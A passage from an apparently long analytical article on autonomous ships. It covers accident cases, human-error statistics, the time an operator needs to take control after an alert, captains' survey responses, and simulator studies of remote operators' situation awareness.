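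The MAIB concluded that the chief officer of *Daroja* was distracted and had become complacent, almost certainly in part because the ship visited the same three ports twice a week. It ruled out fatigue. The master trusted his officers and did little to supervise them. The MAIB thought a second lookout would almost certainly have spotted *Erin Wood*, but the ship's procedures required one only in the dark. The radar could also have sounded a collision alarm, but only if the chief officer had first selected *Erin Wood* as a target.

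"Complacency" describes the chief officer's behaviour more than it explains it. The ship's managers afterwards issued new guidance on mobile phones and watchkeeping, and raised the chair by about 30 centimetres. These changes suggest some of the conditions behind the behaviour.

### Officers who fall asleep

Many ships have a bridge watch alarm, which sounds if the officer does not respond at set intervals. *Daroja*'s alarm was off, but the chief officer was awake and the alarm could not have warned of a collision. On another ship, it might have prevented an accident.

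The container ship *NCL Salten* ran aground near Trondheim on 22 May 2025, a few metres from a house. The second officer told police that he had fallen asleep while alone on watch, and they charged him with negligent navigation, according to *Salvage NCL Salten successful, ship taken to port* (2025) in the trade magazine SWZ|Maritime. The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025) reports that Norwegian inspectors later confirmed the watch alarm had been off before the grounding. A post in the forum thread *Ship aground in garden near Trondheim, Norway* says that a lookout had gone off watch at 04:20, soon after sunrise.

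The evidence on the cause is thinner than for the other two accidents. The officer's own statement is the only basis for saying he fell asleep. The inspection confirmed that the alarm was off, but not who switched it off or why. Neither source shows how much rest he had had. *NCL Salten grounds again in Norway* (Kusier, 2025) reports that the ship had also grounded in 2023 and 2024. Those groundings may have had different causes, but three in three years are a reason to examine how the company ran the ship as well as what the officer did.

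The role of fatigue is clearer in the loss of the fishing vessel *Eileen Rita*, which struck an island near Boston in April 2025 and later sank. The NTSB found that the captain had fallen asleep after getting only eight hours of sleep in the previous 48, in three short periods, according to Baird Maritime's *Captain's exhaustion ends in fishing vessel grounding*. He needed more rest, someone to share the watch or an alarm loud enough to wake him, and better displays would not have helped.

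On the *Royal Majesty*, *Daroja* and *NCL Salten*, an alarm was off or had a useless setting. These cases are hard to classify as either faults or errors. An alarm left at zero is an error by whoever should have reset it, but for the officer who takes over the next watch, it acts like a fault that gives no warning.

### What ship officers expect automation to do to them

Over-reliance can also gradually erode skills that officers no longer practise. Many of the captains and mates in Aalberg and Kongsvik's survey feared this. In Norwegian SciTech News, Aalberg compares it to driving with satellite navigation and automatic gears and then suddenly having to use a map and a gear stick. The captain of a ferry that always ran autonomously would lose the feel for manoeuvring in bad weather and for managing an emergency, such as evacuating hundreds of passengers.

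The researchers sorted the answers into 12 themes, which also include the reliability of the equipment, the ability to override it and the need for enough crew on board. One officer wanted several separate systems to do the same job and check whether they agreed, a safeguard the *Royal Majesty* lacked. Others wrote that people must monitor the automation and step in when it fails. This is hard to reconcile with the fear of losing skills, because officers expect monitoring to make them less alert and less practised.

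The answers are opinions, and few of the officers are likely to have had much experience of autonomous ships. Aalberg thinks that clearer information and a chance to try the systems might ease some of the concerns, while other concerns need further development and research. Skill loss is probably one of those, since an officer's skills would not have time to fade during a short trial.

### What the human-error percentages can show

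People who argue for autonomous ships often say that human error is involved in 60 to 90% of maritime accidents. Hoem and colleagues start from this range and also cite the 75% used by the insurer Allianz. B. S. Dhillon's 2007 book on human error in transport gives 79% for groundings of towing vessels, 84 to 88% for tanker accidents and 89 to 96% for collisions. The European figure of 58% is just below the 60 to 90% range.

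These figures measure different things. Some cover a single type of ship or accident. The European figure counts accidental events, and one accident can include several. Some studies count every accident to which an error contributed, while others assign each event to one category. Human error clearly contributes to most accidents, but the figures are too inconsistent to be used to estimate how many accidents automation would prevent.

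One would also expect human error in a high percentage of accidents on ships where people do most of the work. If people plan the voyage, watch the traffic, set the alarms and maintain the machinery, their errors will appear in most accidents even if they seldom make any. To compare people with automation, researchers would need to know how often each fails at the same task in the same conditions.

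Critics reply that human error often follows from poor design. The NTSB cites research on 100 marine casualties in which inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35% of the accidents and poor equipment design to about a third. Kilskar and Johnsen, cited by Hoem and colleagues, reviewed 14 British accident reports and found that poor displays, alarm problems and insufficient training had contributed to several of the accidents. One accident can involve both human error and poor design, so even if human error contributes to 90% of accidents, design can contribute to more than 10%.

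The reply is more convincing for some accidents than for others. It is convincing for the *Royal Majesty*, because rested officers with valid certificates all trusted a display that gave no sign of the fault. Removing them and keeping the equipment would not have prevented the grounding. It is only partly convincing for *Daroja*. The chair and the practice of standing watch alone made the error more likely, but the chief officer had a working radar in front of him and did not look at it. Automation that compared the ships' courses and raised the alarm by itself could well have prevented that collision. For *NCL Salten*, nobody can judge how far design was to blame without knowing why the watch alarm was off.

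The critics also object that accident statistics leave out the times when people save the ship, as the crews of the *Tarnfjord* and the *Wellamo* did. Suppose that equipment failures endanger a fleet 100 times a year. The crews recover from 96 of them, so four accidents follow, and the crews' own errors cause another 16. The statistics will show 20 accidents, 80% of them due to human error. If the crews were replaced with automation that never made those errors but recovered from only 80 of the 100 failures, there would still be 20 accidents a year, none of them due to crew error. The fleet would be safer than before if the automation recovered from more than 80 failures, and more dangerous if it recovered from fewer. The 80% human-error figure would be the same in either case, because it describes only the accidents that happened under the old crews.

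## The time available and the time needed to take control

When the automation cannot solve a problem, the ship has to stay out of danger until an operator is ready to take over. The operator may be at a screen, at lunch or asleep. Designers can check whether a handover will work by comparing how long the automation can keep the ship safe with how long the operator needs to take control.

### From detection to a change of course

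A handover has seven stages. Suppose a container ship is crossing an ocean at night with nobody on the bridge, and several vessels ahead are converging in a way the ship's automation cannot handle.

1. The automation detects that it will need help.
2. It alerts the operator, for instance by ringing a bell in a cabin.
3. The operator reaches the controls.
4. The operator works out what is happening.
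5. The operator decides what to do.
6. The operator takes control and gives the order.
7. The ship responds, though a heavy ship carries on along its old course for a while after the rudder moves.

Engineers can time the equipment in advance. For example, IMO allows three seconds for changing over to manual steering, which is a small part of the sixth stage. But the third, fourth and fifth stages depend on where the operator is, how alert they are and what the screens show. More information does not always help. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) warns that during a transfer, sensor data may arrive faster and in greater volume than a remote operator can process.

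Researchers have studied handovers in cars far more than on ships, but they often measure only the time until the driver first responds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of driving studies, measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input. A driver who grabs the wheel has taken over by this measure, even without knowing why the alarm sounded. The time needed on a ship has to include understanding the situation, because an operator who puts the rudder over sooner may turn towards another vessel.

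### The response deadline and the maximum response time

The idea of setting a time limit for the operator goes back at least to Rødseth (2018), in *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors*. He described a maximum time between the ship entering a state that only a person can handle and the automation giving up on the operator and starting a fallback action. In 2021, Rødseth and colleagues defined two separate times:

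- The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest time the operator needs to reach the controls, gain situation awareness and be ready to act.
- The response deadline, T_DL, is the minimum time for which the automation can keep the ship safe without the operator.

Both apply to a particular scenario, such as an ocean passage at night with the crew asleep. The condition for a safe handover is

T_DL > T_MR

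T_DL is the minimum time for which the automation can keep the ship safe, and T_MR is the maximum time the operator needs to get ready to take control. If T_DL is longer than T_MR, the operator will therefore be ready in time on every occasion.

The deadline and the response time can be compared only if both are measured from the alert. *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (Fjørtoft and Rødseth, 2020) measured the deadline from when the automation detected a potential problem, but the response time from when it warned the operator. If the automation takes a minute to confirm the problem before sounding the alarm, the operator has a minute less to respond.

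The deadline also has to leave time for the ship to respond. If a collision is 15 minutes away and the avoiding turn takes seven, T_DL is eight minutes. Counting from detection, the full requirement is

time until the danger > delay before the alert + T_MR + time for the manoeuvre

In *Three-Stage Predictive Warning System for Human Takeover in Automated Inland Vessels*, Hornig, Moser and colleagues describe a warning system for river vessels that follow a set track without regard to obstacles. The system allows 40 seconds for the skipper to reach the controls, assess the situation and plan, plus five seconds for the interval between checks and five for the calculation. It predicts where the vessel will be after those 50 seconds and calculates whether it could still steer clear of obstacles from there. In the simulations, a 105-metre vessel moving at 2.5 metres a second travelled 125 metres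 in that time. The calculation assumes that the skipper only steers, so slowing down as well gives some extra margin.

Each function on a ship has its own deadline for the operator to take control, and the shortest deadline applies to the whole ship. If the navigation system can run for another hour but an engine problem needs attention within ten minutes, the operator has ten minutes to take control.

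### Cooperation modes and rough response times

Rødseth and colleagues use the two times to define how people and automation share control. The table follows the 2023 version by Rødseth and Wennersberg, who include full autonomy for completeness but think it unlikely on ships.

| Cooperation mode | Who is in control | What the operator may do | Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator exclusive | The operator | Must be able to act immediately | T_DL and T_MR are both zero |
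| Operator assisted | The operator, with help from the automation | May leave the controls briefly, using their own judgement | The automation cannot calculate T_DL, so T_MR has to be zero |
| Constrained autonomous | The automation | May do other things until an alert comes | T_DL is longer than T_MR |
| Full autonomy | The automation | Is not needed | T_DL is infinite |

A ship can change mode several times during a voyage. Its bridge might be empty on a calm night at sea and fully staffed in port.

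In the operator-assisted mode, an officer who leaves the bridge for a few minutes no longer has a response time of zero. This is safe only if the officer has correctly judged how long the ship can do without them. The skipper of the *Erin Wood* misjudged this when he left the bridge after changing course.

In the constrained autonomous mode, the automation makes this judgement. It has to alert the operator before it reaches the limit of what it can handle, so that the operator has time to take control. It can therefore run unattended only in a smaller range of conditions than it could technically manage, and that range shrinks as the time the operator needs increases.

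Rødseth and colleagues suggest rough values for T_MR of one minute for crew who are awake but busy with another task and 20 minutes for crew who are asleep and have to come to the controls. A year earlier, Fjørtoft and Rødseth allowed up to two minutes for an operator busy with other work and 10 minutes for someone elsewhere on board, possibly asleep. Both papers give the numbers as indications, and the difference between 10 and 20 minutes shows how uncertain they are.

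Rødseth and Wennersberg think that less than a minute is very likely to be enough for an operator ashore to take control. They draw partly on a study of car drivers in which seven seconds seemed sufficient, though they acknowledge that people gain situation awareness differently on ships. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites early experiments on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that taking control requires more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. A minute may therefore be enough for a simple problem, but it leaves little spare time for a complicated one.

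### What captains say about being called to the bridge

Crewed ships provide some evidence about people who have to come from elsewhere on board to take control. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 47 master mariners, the officers qualified to command a ship, about what happens when a junior officer calls the captain to the bridge. The captain has not been steering and may know nothing about the problem, so for the captain the ship has in effect been running by itself.

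On average, the respondents said they needed 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances. The longest answers were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call. Experienced captains did not report shorter times than less experienced ones.

In their most recent emergency call, respondents took 3.2 minutes on average and had a time budget (the time available before it was too late) of 10.3 minutes. In their most stressful call, they took 3.1 minutes but had only 8.1. Wróbel and colleagues infer that captains respond to every call as fast as they can and find out on arrival how urgent it is.

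These averages leave a margin of five to seven minutes, but some captains may still have arrived too late, for example if they had three minutes and needed five. Respondents most often named collision avoidance as the reason for their most stressful call, although they had probably dealt with many such situations. Wróbel and colleagues suspect that junior officers had called some respondents too late.

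The junior officer also makes the captain's task easier by staying at the controls and explaining the problem. Of the 37 respondents who rated the handover in their most stressful call, 27 called the officer's handover effective, nine partly effective and one ineffective. Only 18 called the bridge alarms and messages effective, while eight called them partly effective and 11 ineffective. On an unmanned bridge, the captain would have only the alarms and displays to start from, so three minutes may be too optimistic.

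An operator ashore would usually be sitting close to the controls, which should save time. It is hard to tell how much, because Wróbel and colleagues are inconsistent about whether their survey times include the walk to the bridge. Their survey question included the walk, and Christensen and colleagues read the results that way, but Wróbel and colleagues write in their discussion that the times do not account for it.

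Self-reported times are weak evidence. Few people look at a clock when an alarm wakes them, and their memory of how long a frightening few minutes lasted may be wrong by a large factor. The sample is also small, and ten of the 47 respondents did not answer every question. Wróbel and colleagues could not calculate a response rate because companies and associations had passed the invitation on. The survey shows that captains estimate the time in minutes rather than seconds and that their answers vary widely, but it cannot provide a value for T_MR.

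### Two ships meeting head-on

When two ships approach each other head-on, each at 18 knots, the distance between them shrinks by 36 nautical miles an hour, or 0.6 a minute. If the operator needs ten minutes to take control, the ships will be six nautical miles closer by the time the operator is ready to act.

The ship then needs room to turn. Suppose it turns 30 degrees to starboard, the other ship fails to turn, and the operator wants to pass one nautical mile clear. By geometry, the ships must still be about 3.9 miles apart when the turn takes effect. Allowing half a minute for the ship to start turning brings this to 4.2 miles, or seven minutes at the original closing speed.

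| Operator's response time | Distance closed during the response | Distance apart when the alert must sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.6 nautical miles | 4.8 nautical miles |
| 3 minutes | 1.8 nautical miles | 6.0 nautical miles |
| 10 minutes | 6.0 nautical miles | 10.2 nautical miles |
| 20 minutes | 12.0 nautical miles | 16.2 nautical miles |

The sensors have to detect the other ship from even further away, because the automation needs time to track it and recognise the danger. Rødseth and Wennersberg think a 20-minute deadline may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar. This seems reasonable if the other vessel is a large steel ship, but a yacht or a small fishing boat gives a much weaker echo. If the boat is drifting, the ship closes on it at only 0.3 miles a minute, but that is still six miles in 20 minutes, before any allowance for the turn.

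Slowing down adds limited time because the other ship keeps approaching. If the ship halves its speed to 9 knots, the time the two ships take to close 12 miles increases from 20 minutes to almost 27.

The example also shows why a designer should not use the average response time. Suppose the designer rounds the captains' emergency average to three minutes and sets the alert to sound at six miles, ten minutes before the ships would meet if neither turned. A captain who needs ten minutes, the longest answer in the survey, would be ready only as the ships collided. Another nine of the 47 captains said they would need five minutes in an emergency, so at least a fifth of the group would miss a three-minute deadline.

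Operators can need more time to take control than the longest time reported in a survey. A larger group would probably include somebody slower, and each captain will sometimes take longer than usual. An operator who has fallen ill or sleeps through the alarm may never respond. A designer therefore has to choose a time that operators will very rarely exceed and prepare a fallback state for when they do.

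The German research project B ZERO had to choose such limits for a ship whose bridge would be empty for eight hours at a time, with the crew still on board. *Learning to Swim* (Ugé and Hochgeschurz, 2021) gives the project's preliminary values. If the ship has to give way to another vessel, the system calls an officer when the two are due to pass within 1.5 nautical miles in 12 minutes or less. If the other vessel has to give way, the limit is 15 minutes.

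At the closing speed in the example, 12 minutes corresponds to 7.2 miles. The 30-degree turn would take seven minutes and leave five for the officer, which is enough for the average captain in the survey but not for the slowest. A 60-degree turn needs less room but would still leave less than nine minutes. Neither turn would leave close to the 20 minutes that Rødseth and colleagues allow for a sleeping crew. However, the system should normally prevent such a close encounter from developing. When it alerts the officer, it also proposes manoeuvres, so the officer can choose one and leave the automation in control.

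### When the automation cannot know its deadline

The operator's response time can be measured in drills, but T_DL is harder to establish because it is a forecast. Rødseth and Wennersberg describe it as how far ahead the automation can reliably predict that it will not need the operator.

Some limits on autonomous operation are easy to predict. Before the voyage, B ZERO's planners mark shallow water and areas with a vessel traffic service as unsuitable for autonomous operation, and the system calls the officer 12 minutes before the ship reaches one. The planners could easily extend this warning to half an hour, since the chart shows where the area begins.

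Other ships are much less predictable. Suppose an oncoming ship is six miles ahead of the autonomous ship and due to pass two miles to one side, with both again making 18 knots. There is no danger as long as the oncoming ship holds its course, but if it turns about 37 degrees towards the autonomous ship, the two will collide 11 minutes later unless one of them changes course or speed. A sleeping officer could not take control in time, even if the alarm sounded at the moment of the turn.

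Designers can deal with this in two ways, and both have drawbacks. If the automation assumes the worst about how every ship will behave, it will call the officer whenever one comes within many miles, and the officer will get little rest. If it assumes that other ships will behave as expected, it will call less often, but T_DL will no longer be a guaranteed minimum. Rødseth and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a probable outcome may be unacceptably risky. The condition is therefore easiest to meet on an almost empty sea, where the automation has few people's decisions to predict.

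The automation may also fail to detect that it has reached a limit. Christensen and colleagues note that conventional systems track the position and movement of objects but do not interpret a flag that means divers are in the water, or a fire on a nearby vessel. If a system detects only a stationary object with enough room to pass, nothing triggers an alert to the operator. Their prototype checks camera images for unusual scenes. When it finds one, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, chooses either a short, cautious manoeuvre or holding position until the operator takes control. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered within ten seconds interpreted the scenes almost as well as slower ones. This can give the operator more time, but only if the first check detects the unusual scene, and that check has been tested only in a small experiment.

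Some faults come without warning. When the *Tarnfjord*'s rudder went the wrong way, the two crews had less than a minute to spare. B ZERO's rules call for an officer to take over immediately if the radar, the steering gear or any of several other systems fails, but an officer in a cabin needs time to reach the bridge. The remaining equipment must therefore keep the ship safe until the officer is ready. This means designers have to calculate T_DL for the ship as it would be after a fault, with one radar dead or the rudder jammed. A ship that cannot steer may be safe for hours on an empty sea but only for seconds in a narrow channel.

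After a silent fault, no alert prompts the operator to start taking control. On the *Royal Majesty*, a T_DL calculated from the false GPS position would have shown plenty of time to respond. Rødseth and Wennersberg call their condition a necessary criterion for the safe use of autonomy, but it is not sufficient, because the calculated deadline may be wrong and an operator who is ready in time may still make the wrong decision.

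### The Polaris plan for an unmanned bridge

Shipping companies are now considering an empty bridge on very large cargo ships. In June 2026, the classification society ABS (2026), which sets technical standards for ships and checks that they meet them, announced a joint study with the Korean shipping company Polaris, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the navigation company Avikus. They aim to develop a way to leave the bridge of a 325,000-tonne ore carrier unmanned in low-risk conditions, such as an open-ocean passage. The agreement covers a concept study and ends with a technical publication, so it does not mean such a ship is about to sail.

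The open ocean is a sensible place to start using an unmanned bridge, and an ore carrier spends much of its working life there. How quickly the officers could take control would depend mainly on what they were doing while the bridge was empty. According to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*, the technology might reduce labour hours as well as improve safety. Officers doing paperwork one deck below might be ready in a few minutes. If the labour saving comes from letting them sleep, the automation may have to control the ship alone for 20 minutes.

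An ore carrier's low speed does not make the problem much easier. If one travelling at 14 knots meets an 18-knot container ship head-on, the gap shrinks by about 0.53 miles a minute, or 10.7 miles in 20 minutes. The slower ship also takes longer to move out of the way. To pass one mile clear with a 30-degree turn, it has to be on its new course while the other ship is still about 4.4 miles away. The alert must therefore sound when the ships are just over 15 miles apart, compared with 16.2 miles at 18 knots. It must sound earlier still if a fully loaded ship takes long to start turning.

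Polaris plans to derive human response times from real crew operations and use its operating data to set the boundary between human and automated control. Measurements from its own ships would be better than estimates and memories, but ordinary operations produce few emergencies. In the survey by Wróbel and colleagues, the 38 captains who had received emergency calls to the bridge had received about 11 on average over their careers. A year of records from one fleet may contain too few calls to show how slow the slowest responses are, and each time an officer would already have been on the bridge to steer and explain the situation. Polaris could collect the missing data through unannounced night drills in which an officer wakes to an alarm, walks to a dark bridge and has to work out the traffic from the displays alone.

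## Regaining situation awareness after an alert

Before acting, an operator who reaches the controls in time still has to find out what triggered the alert, what the ship is doing, what the other ships will do next, and which options are left.

Knowing what triggered the alert helps the operator judge which information to trust. If the cause was heavy traffic, the radar picture is probably sound and the operator can use it to plan, but if the radar has failed, the screen may be missing a ship. The automation may also be halfway through a manoeuvre, so that the ship is already slowing or has its rudder over when the operator takes the joystick. The other ships keep moving, and the operator has fewer options as time passes. A turn to starboard that was safe when the alarm sounded may lead onto a shoal two minutes later.

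According to the shipping magazine Hansa (2021), an operator who has spent weeks watching ships that run well may suddenly have too much to take in when an alarm sounds and they call up everything that might explain it. Engineers want a quick handover so that a person can solve the problem, while human-factors specialists want to give that person time to catch up. The two groups could disagree widely about how long the handover should take ("Six seconds or six minutes?").

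### What operators look for

In *Analysis of Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operator Using Simulator*, Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues describe an experiment at Japan's National Maritime Research Institute. Three people from the institute each watched a simulated 16.5-metre vessel steer itself between waypoints. Partway along the route, the researchers made the remote system fail, and the view ahead disappeared. They paused the simulation, asked each subject what they had noticed and planned to do, and then had them steer by hand towards the next waypoint.

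The subjects wanted to know their own ship's position, speed and rudder angle before a breakdown. They also wanted to know the positions, speeds and headings of other ships, and the locations of shallows and of open water without traffic. When steering by hand, they prioritised their own ship's condition over the other ships. If the view ahead never came back, they would centre the rudder and stop.

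An operator has to collect much of this knowledge before the alert. The three subjects had been watching the ship all along, whereas an operator busy with other work would have to start from nothing.

An eye-tracker recorded where three people looked. Two spent 72 to 92% of the time looking at the view ahead. The other spent less than a third of the time on it and divided the rest mainly between the chart and the ship's instruments. All three looked at the chart more after they had lost the view once. Three people are too few to show which habit works better, and the study did not measure how quickly anyone understood the situation.

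Interviews with people who already operate uncrewed vessels are another way to find out what operators need, and Lynch (2025) used them as one of several methods in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*. Lynch first reviewed the literature and identified seven factors in the decisions people make with automation, including trust, transparency and situation awareness. The thesis also compares what an uncrewed aircraft's crew did with what they were supposed to do during a landing attempt that ended in a crash. From the interviews, Lynch derived principles for design and training, which cover what operators should expect of the automation, how to support them as supervisors, how they process digital information, and how they handle faults and recover the ship. These methods are good at finding gaps in what operators know, but an experiment is needed to measure how quickly operators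 fill them.

### What operators lose ashore

An operator ashore cannot feel the ship roll or hear its engine. *Advancing maritime technology*, a 2024 study of engine-room monitoring, cites research by Yoshida and colleagues on how people on board perceive the state of their ship. Sight came first, followed by balance, the sense of temperature, hearing and smell. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019) calls this direct experience "ship sense".

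Operators ashore also have a narrower view. The Japanese simulator did not show what was behind the ship, so Kawashima and colleagues judged that operators would have trouble keeping track of vessels there. *Daroja* approached the *Erin Wood* from behind. The researchers also concluded from the subjects' answers that a joystick is hard to use because the operator cannot feel through it how far the rudder has moved.

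In *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, six people supervised simulated unmanned cargo ships through a prototype built on a complete ship's bridge system. Even though the researchers assumed that the components were reliable, problems remained, and the limits of human perception were prominent among them.

If designers replaced each lost cue with another reading on the screen, an operator who had to search through all the readings after an alarm could easily miss the important ones. In a 2014 study that Arholm describes, Porathe and colleagues asked six bridge officers what a person ashore would need to know and collected 165 pieces of information.

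The pictures also arrive late. A ship at 18 knots covers about nine metres a second, so with a one-second delay the operator sees it about nine metres behind its true position. On the open sea, where traffic develops over several minutes, this hardly affects the operator's understanding. The delay matters more when the operator steers by hand near a quay, because the command takes time to reach the ship and its effect takes time to appear on the screen. An operator who sees no response may apply too much rudder and then have to correct it.

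### How researchers measure awareness

Researchers cannot observe situation awareness directly. They can ask operators how well they understood the situation, but an operator who missed a ship cannot take it into account when answering. They can track operators' eyes, but people can look at something without noticing it. They can also measure how soon an operator acts, but this does not show whether the operator understood the problem or guessed well.

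Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to test what people know at a given moment. Researchers freeze a simulation without warning, hide the screens and ask questions such as how many vessels are nearby and how much water is under the keel. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record. Separate questions cover perception, comprehension and projection, so researchers can use the scores to identify which of the three broke down.

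*Advancing maritime technology* (2024) shows why the levels need separate questions. Sixteen marine engineers monitored a simulated engine room in four runs of nine and a half minutes, with two faults in each. Each time the simulation froze, they had to choose the correct reading from four options or say whether a system was working adequately. In the last two runs, some of them correctly reported a reading that a fault had changed but did not recognise that anything was wrong, so they had perceived the number without comprehending it. The yes-or-no questions are a rather coarse test of comprehension because someone who guesses will be right half the time.

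Participants in SAGAT experiments also soon learn what the researchers will ask and pay more attention to it than they normally would. In addition, a single freeze cannot show how awareness develops. To measure how quickly awareness recovers after an alert, researchers could freeze the simulation after 10 seconds for some operators, 30 for others and 60 for the rest, and compare their scores. The ship experiments with SAGAT described here tested what people knew while they monitored or steered, not how quickly they regained awareness after an alert.

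### Awareness with the autopilot on

Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, used SAGAT to compare situation awareness when steering by hand and when watching an autopilot. Sixteen students in Berlin, none with a boating licence, steered a simulated 75-metre coastal vessel along one route through a Danish fjord and left a second route to the autopilot. Half of them had only simple sounds to deal with, while the rest had more frequent and more difficult tasks, such as remembering a four-digit number for a minute.

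The researchers froze the simulation three times on each route. The students knew less about the situation when the autopilot was steering (p = 0.0008) and when they had more to do (p = 0.019). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the factor had no effect. It does not measure the size of the effect, and Müller-Plath and colleagues note that the autopilot's effect did not seem very large. The two effects added together, so the autopilot did not offset the extra tasks by freeing the students' attention.

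With the autopilot on, the students were worse at counting nearby vessels but better at remembering buildings on the shore. They were apparently still looking around but paying less attention to what mattered for navigation.

The largest drop was in projection (p = 0.0001). However, the two projection questions covered only how far away the next waypoint was and how the ship would change course there, not what another vessel would do. Students had little reason to remember the next bend while the autopilot was following the route. The result shows that they would have lacked this information if they had suddenly had to steer, but not that they would have failed to foresee a collision.

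Müller-Plath and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the questions probably made the students unrealistically attentive. They are less worried about having tested students instead of professional officers, because their earlier research found no systematic differences between the two groups.

### The Trondheim experiment

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested what happens when people have to act. Each of 32 participants supervised simulated vessels and dealt with two critical events, the first in a handover and the second in a takeover. The researchers varied five conditions:

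- The participant was either a navigator or a gamer.
- The participant monitored passively for 5 or 30 minutes before the event.
- The participant supervised one vessel or three.
- The critical period lasted 20 or 60 seconds.
- A decision support system was either available or not.

Performance fell when participants had three vessels, less time or no decision support. Monitoring time affected how bored they were but had only minor effects on their performance. Navigators and gamers both had useful skills, and neither group did better.

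*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed results, evidently from the same experiment. The 16 navigators and 16 gamers supervised a virtual copy of *milliAmpere2*, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. The ferry detected an approaching boat and stopped to let it pass, which left the ferry in the path of a second boat that would hit it unless the participant intervened.

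The table gives the share of trials in which the participant took control before the collision. The warning was an on-screen request to take control.

| Time until collision | One ferry, warning | One ferry, no warning | Three ferries, warning | Three ferries, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 100% | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All participants took control in time when they had a minute to do so. With 20 seconds, participants usually succeeded if they received a warning or were monitoring only one ferry, but none of those monitoring three ferries without a warning did. They had to switch the main view between ferries, so they might have been looking at the wrong one when the danger arose.

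The time available had the clearest effect on how soon participants took control (p < 0.0001), followed by the warning (p = 0.007) and the number of ferries (p = 0.035). Monitoring time (p = 0.16) and experience (p = 0.99) had no significant effect.

Taking control before the collision is a generous standard, because it includes people who press the button just before impact. Cheng and colleagues therefore also checked whether both boats were still more than 15.4 metres away when the participant took control. That distance is the combined length of the ferry and one boat, and the second boat would cover it in about six seconds. They estimated from their model that participants met this stricter standard in 69% of cases when they had a minute and in 20% when they had 20 seconds.

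Many participants also had difficulty afterwards. Ten sessions ended in a collision before the participant took control and three in a collision after it. Only 12% of the manoeuvres were adequate under the model, which required participants to stay more than 15.4 metres from both boats and to report having followed a plan. This standard is strict for small boats in a narrow canal, especially when the ferry has already stopped for one of them.

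The 32 participants made at most 64 interventions, so the eight combinations in the table had at most eight trials each on average. With so few trials, a share of 0% or 100% is not a reliable estimate of how often operators would fail.

Participants with one ferry had fewer than ten other boats to watch, while those with three ferries had fifteen, so the poorer results may come from the extra ferries, the heavier traffic or both. The warning may differ from the decision support that Veitch and colleagues describe, and it resembles the alert that distinguishes a handover from a takeover. Because the handover always came first, any difference between the handover and the takeover could also reflect practice or tiredness.

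The result for experience does not mean that a control centre can do without navigators. A tiny, joystick-controlled ferry may suit gamers unusually well, and the task was a single manoeuvre in a canal rather than a whole voyage. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Veitch, Alsos and Cheng, 2023) reported that skill, in combination with the number of vessels and decision support, affected performance in the gamers' favour. The published version no longer reports this advantage, and a sample of 32 is too small to settle the question.

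Rødseth and Wennersberg suggest that an operator ashore would need less than a minute. The Trondheim participants all took control within a minute, but they were sitting at the controls, had instructions to keep watching the screens, and could see and hear the alert. The minute also had to cover the manoeuvre. An operator returning from a coffee break would need longer, and the captains whom Wróbel and colleagues surveyed estimated about three minutes for an emergency on a large ship.

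### How many ships one operator can supervise

MUNIN planned for one operator to supervise six ships. Arholm points out that the project's report does not explain how this number was chosen or tested, and that it marks the results as inconclusive. Arholm also describes a different schedule from Porathe's, in which the operator spends five minutes on each ship and then watches all six for half an hour.

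Arholm tested how many vessels one person could supervise, using simulations at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. Thirteen men with some experience of navigation supervised one, three or six simulated vessels in four scenarios. The first scenario had no incident, so that participants would come to trust the automation, and the other three each had an incident. Participants with three or six vessels reported less awareness and a heavier workload than those with one. Arholm concluded that the system could not support adequate awareness of more than one vessel.

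The experiment used the first version of the institute's interface, so the result partly reflects the design of its screens. The groups averaged only four or five people, and people's ratings of their own awareness are weak evidence of what they knew. Still, the Trondheim results are consistent with this one, and neither experiment supports MUNIN's figure.

With 60 seconds available, the Trondheim participants took control in time whether they were supervising one ferry or three. By that generous standard, at least, more time made up for the heavier load. Operators of ships far from land often have many minutes to respond, so the results do not rule out one person supervising several ships on the open ocean. The number of ships one person can supervise therefore depends on how soon each might need help. For example, an operator might manage six ships in mid-ocean but only one entering a harbour.

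Several ships may also need help at once. If each ship needs its operator 5% of the time, independently of the others, then with three ships, two or more would need help at once for about 10 minutes a day. With six ships this rises to 47 minutes, and with ten to about two hours. The overlap could be longer in practice, because one storm or network failure can affect several ships together.

In July 2026, Krogness described a system in which an onshore crew normally sees only the most important information about each of several ships. When one ship has a problem, the screens change to show it in detail. If several have problems at once, another crew takes responsibility. This relieves the first crew, but the second may know nothing about the ship it receives, so the ship has to stay safe long enough for another handover.

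Newer experiments have moved from simulators to real vessels, though on a very small scale. In 2025, Christensen and colleagues reported a study in which five participants overrode the automation of an uncrewed research vessel during a live trial. In interviews, the researchers asked experts to imagine being captains responsible for ten ferries from a control centre ashore. This method helps designers find interface faults before they build the next version, but it cannot show that one person could supervise ten ferries, since nobody in the study did.

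### From half an hour to months of routine

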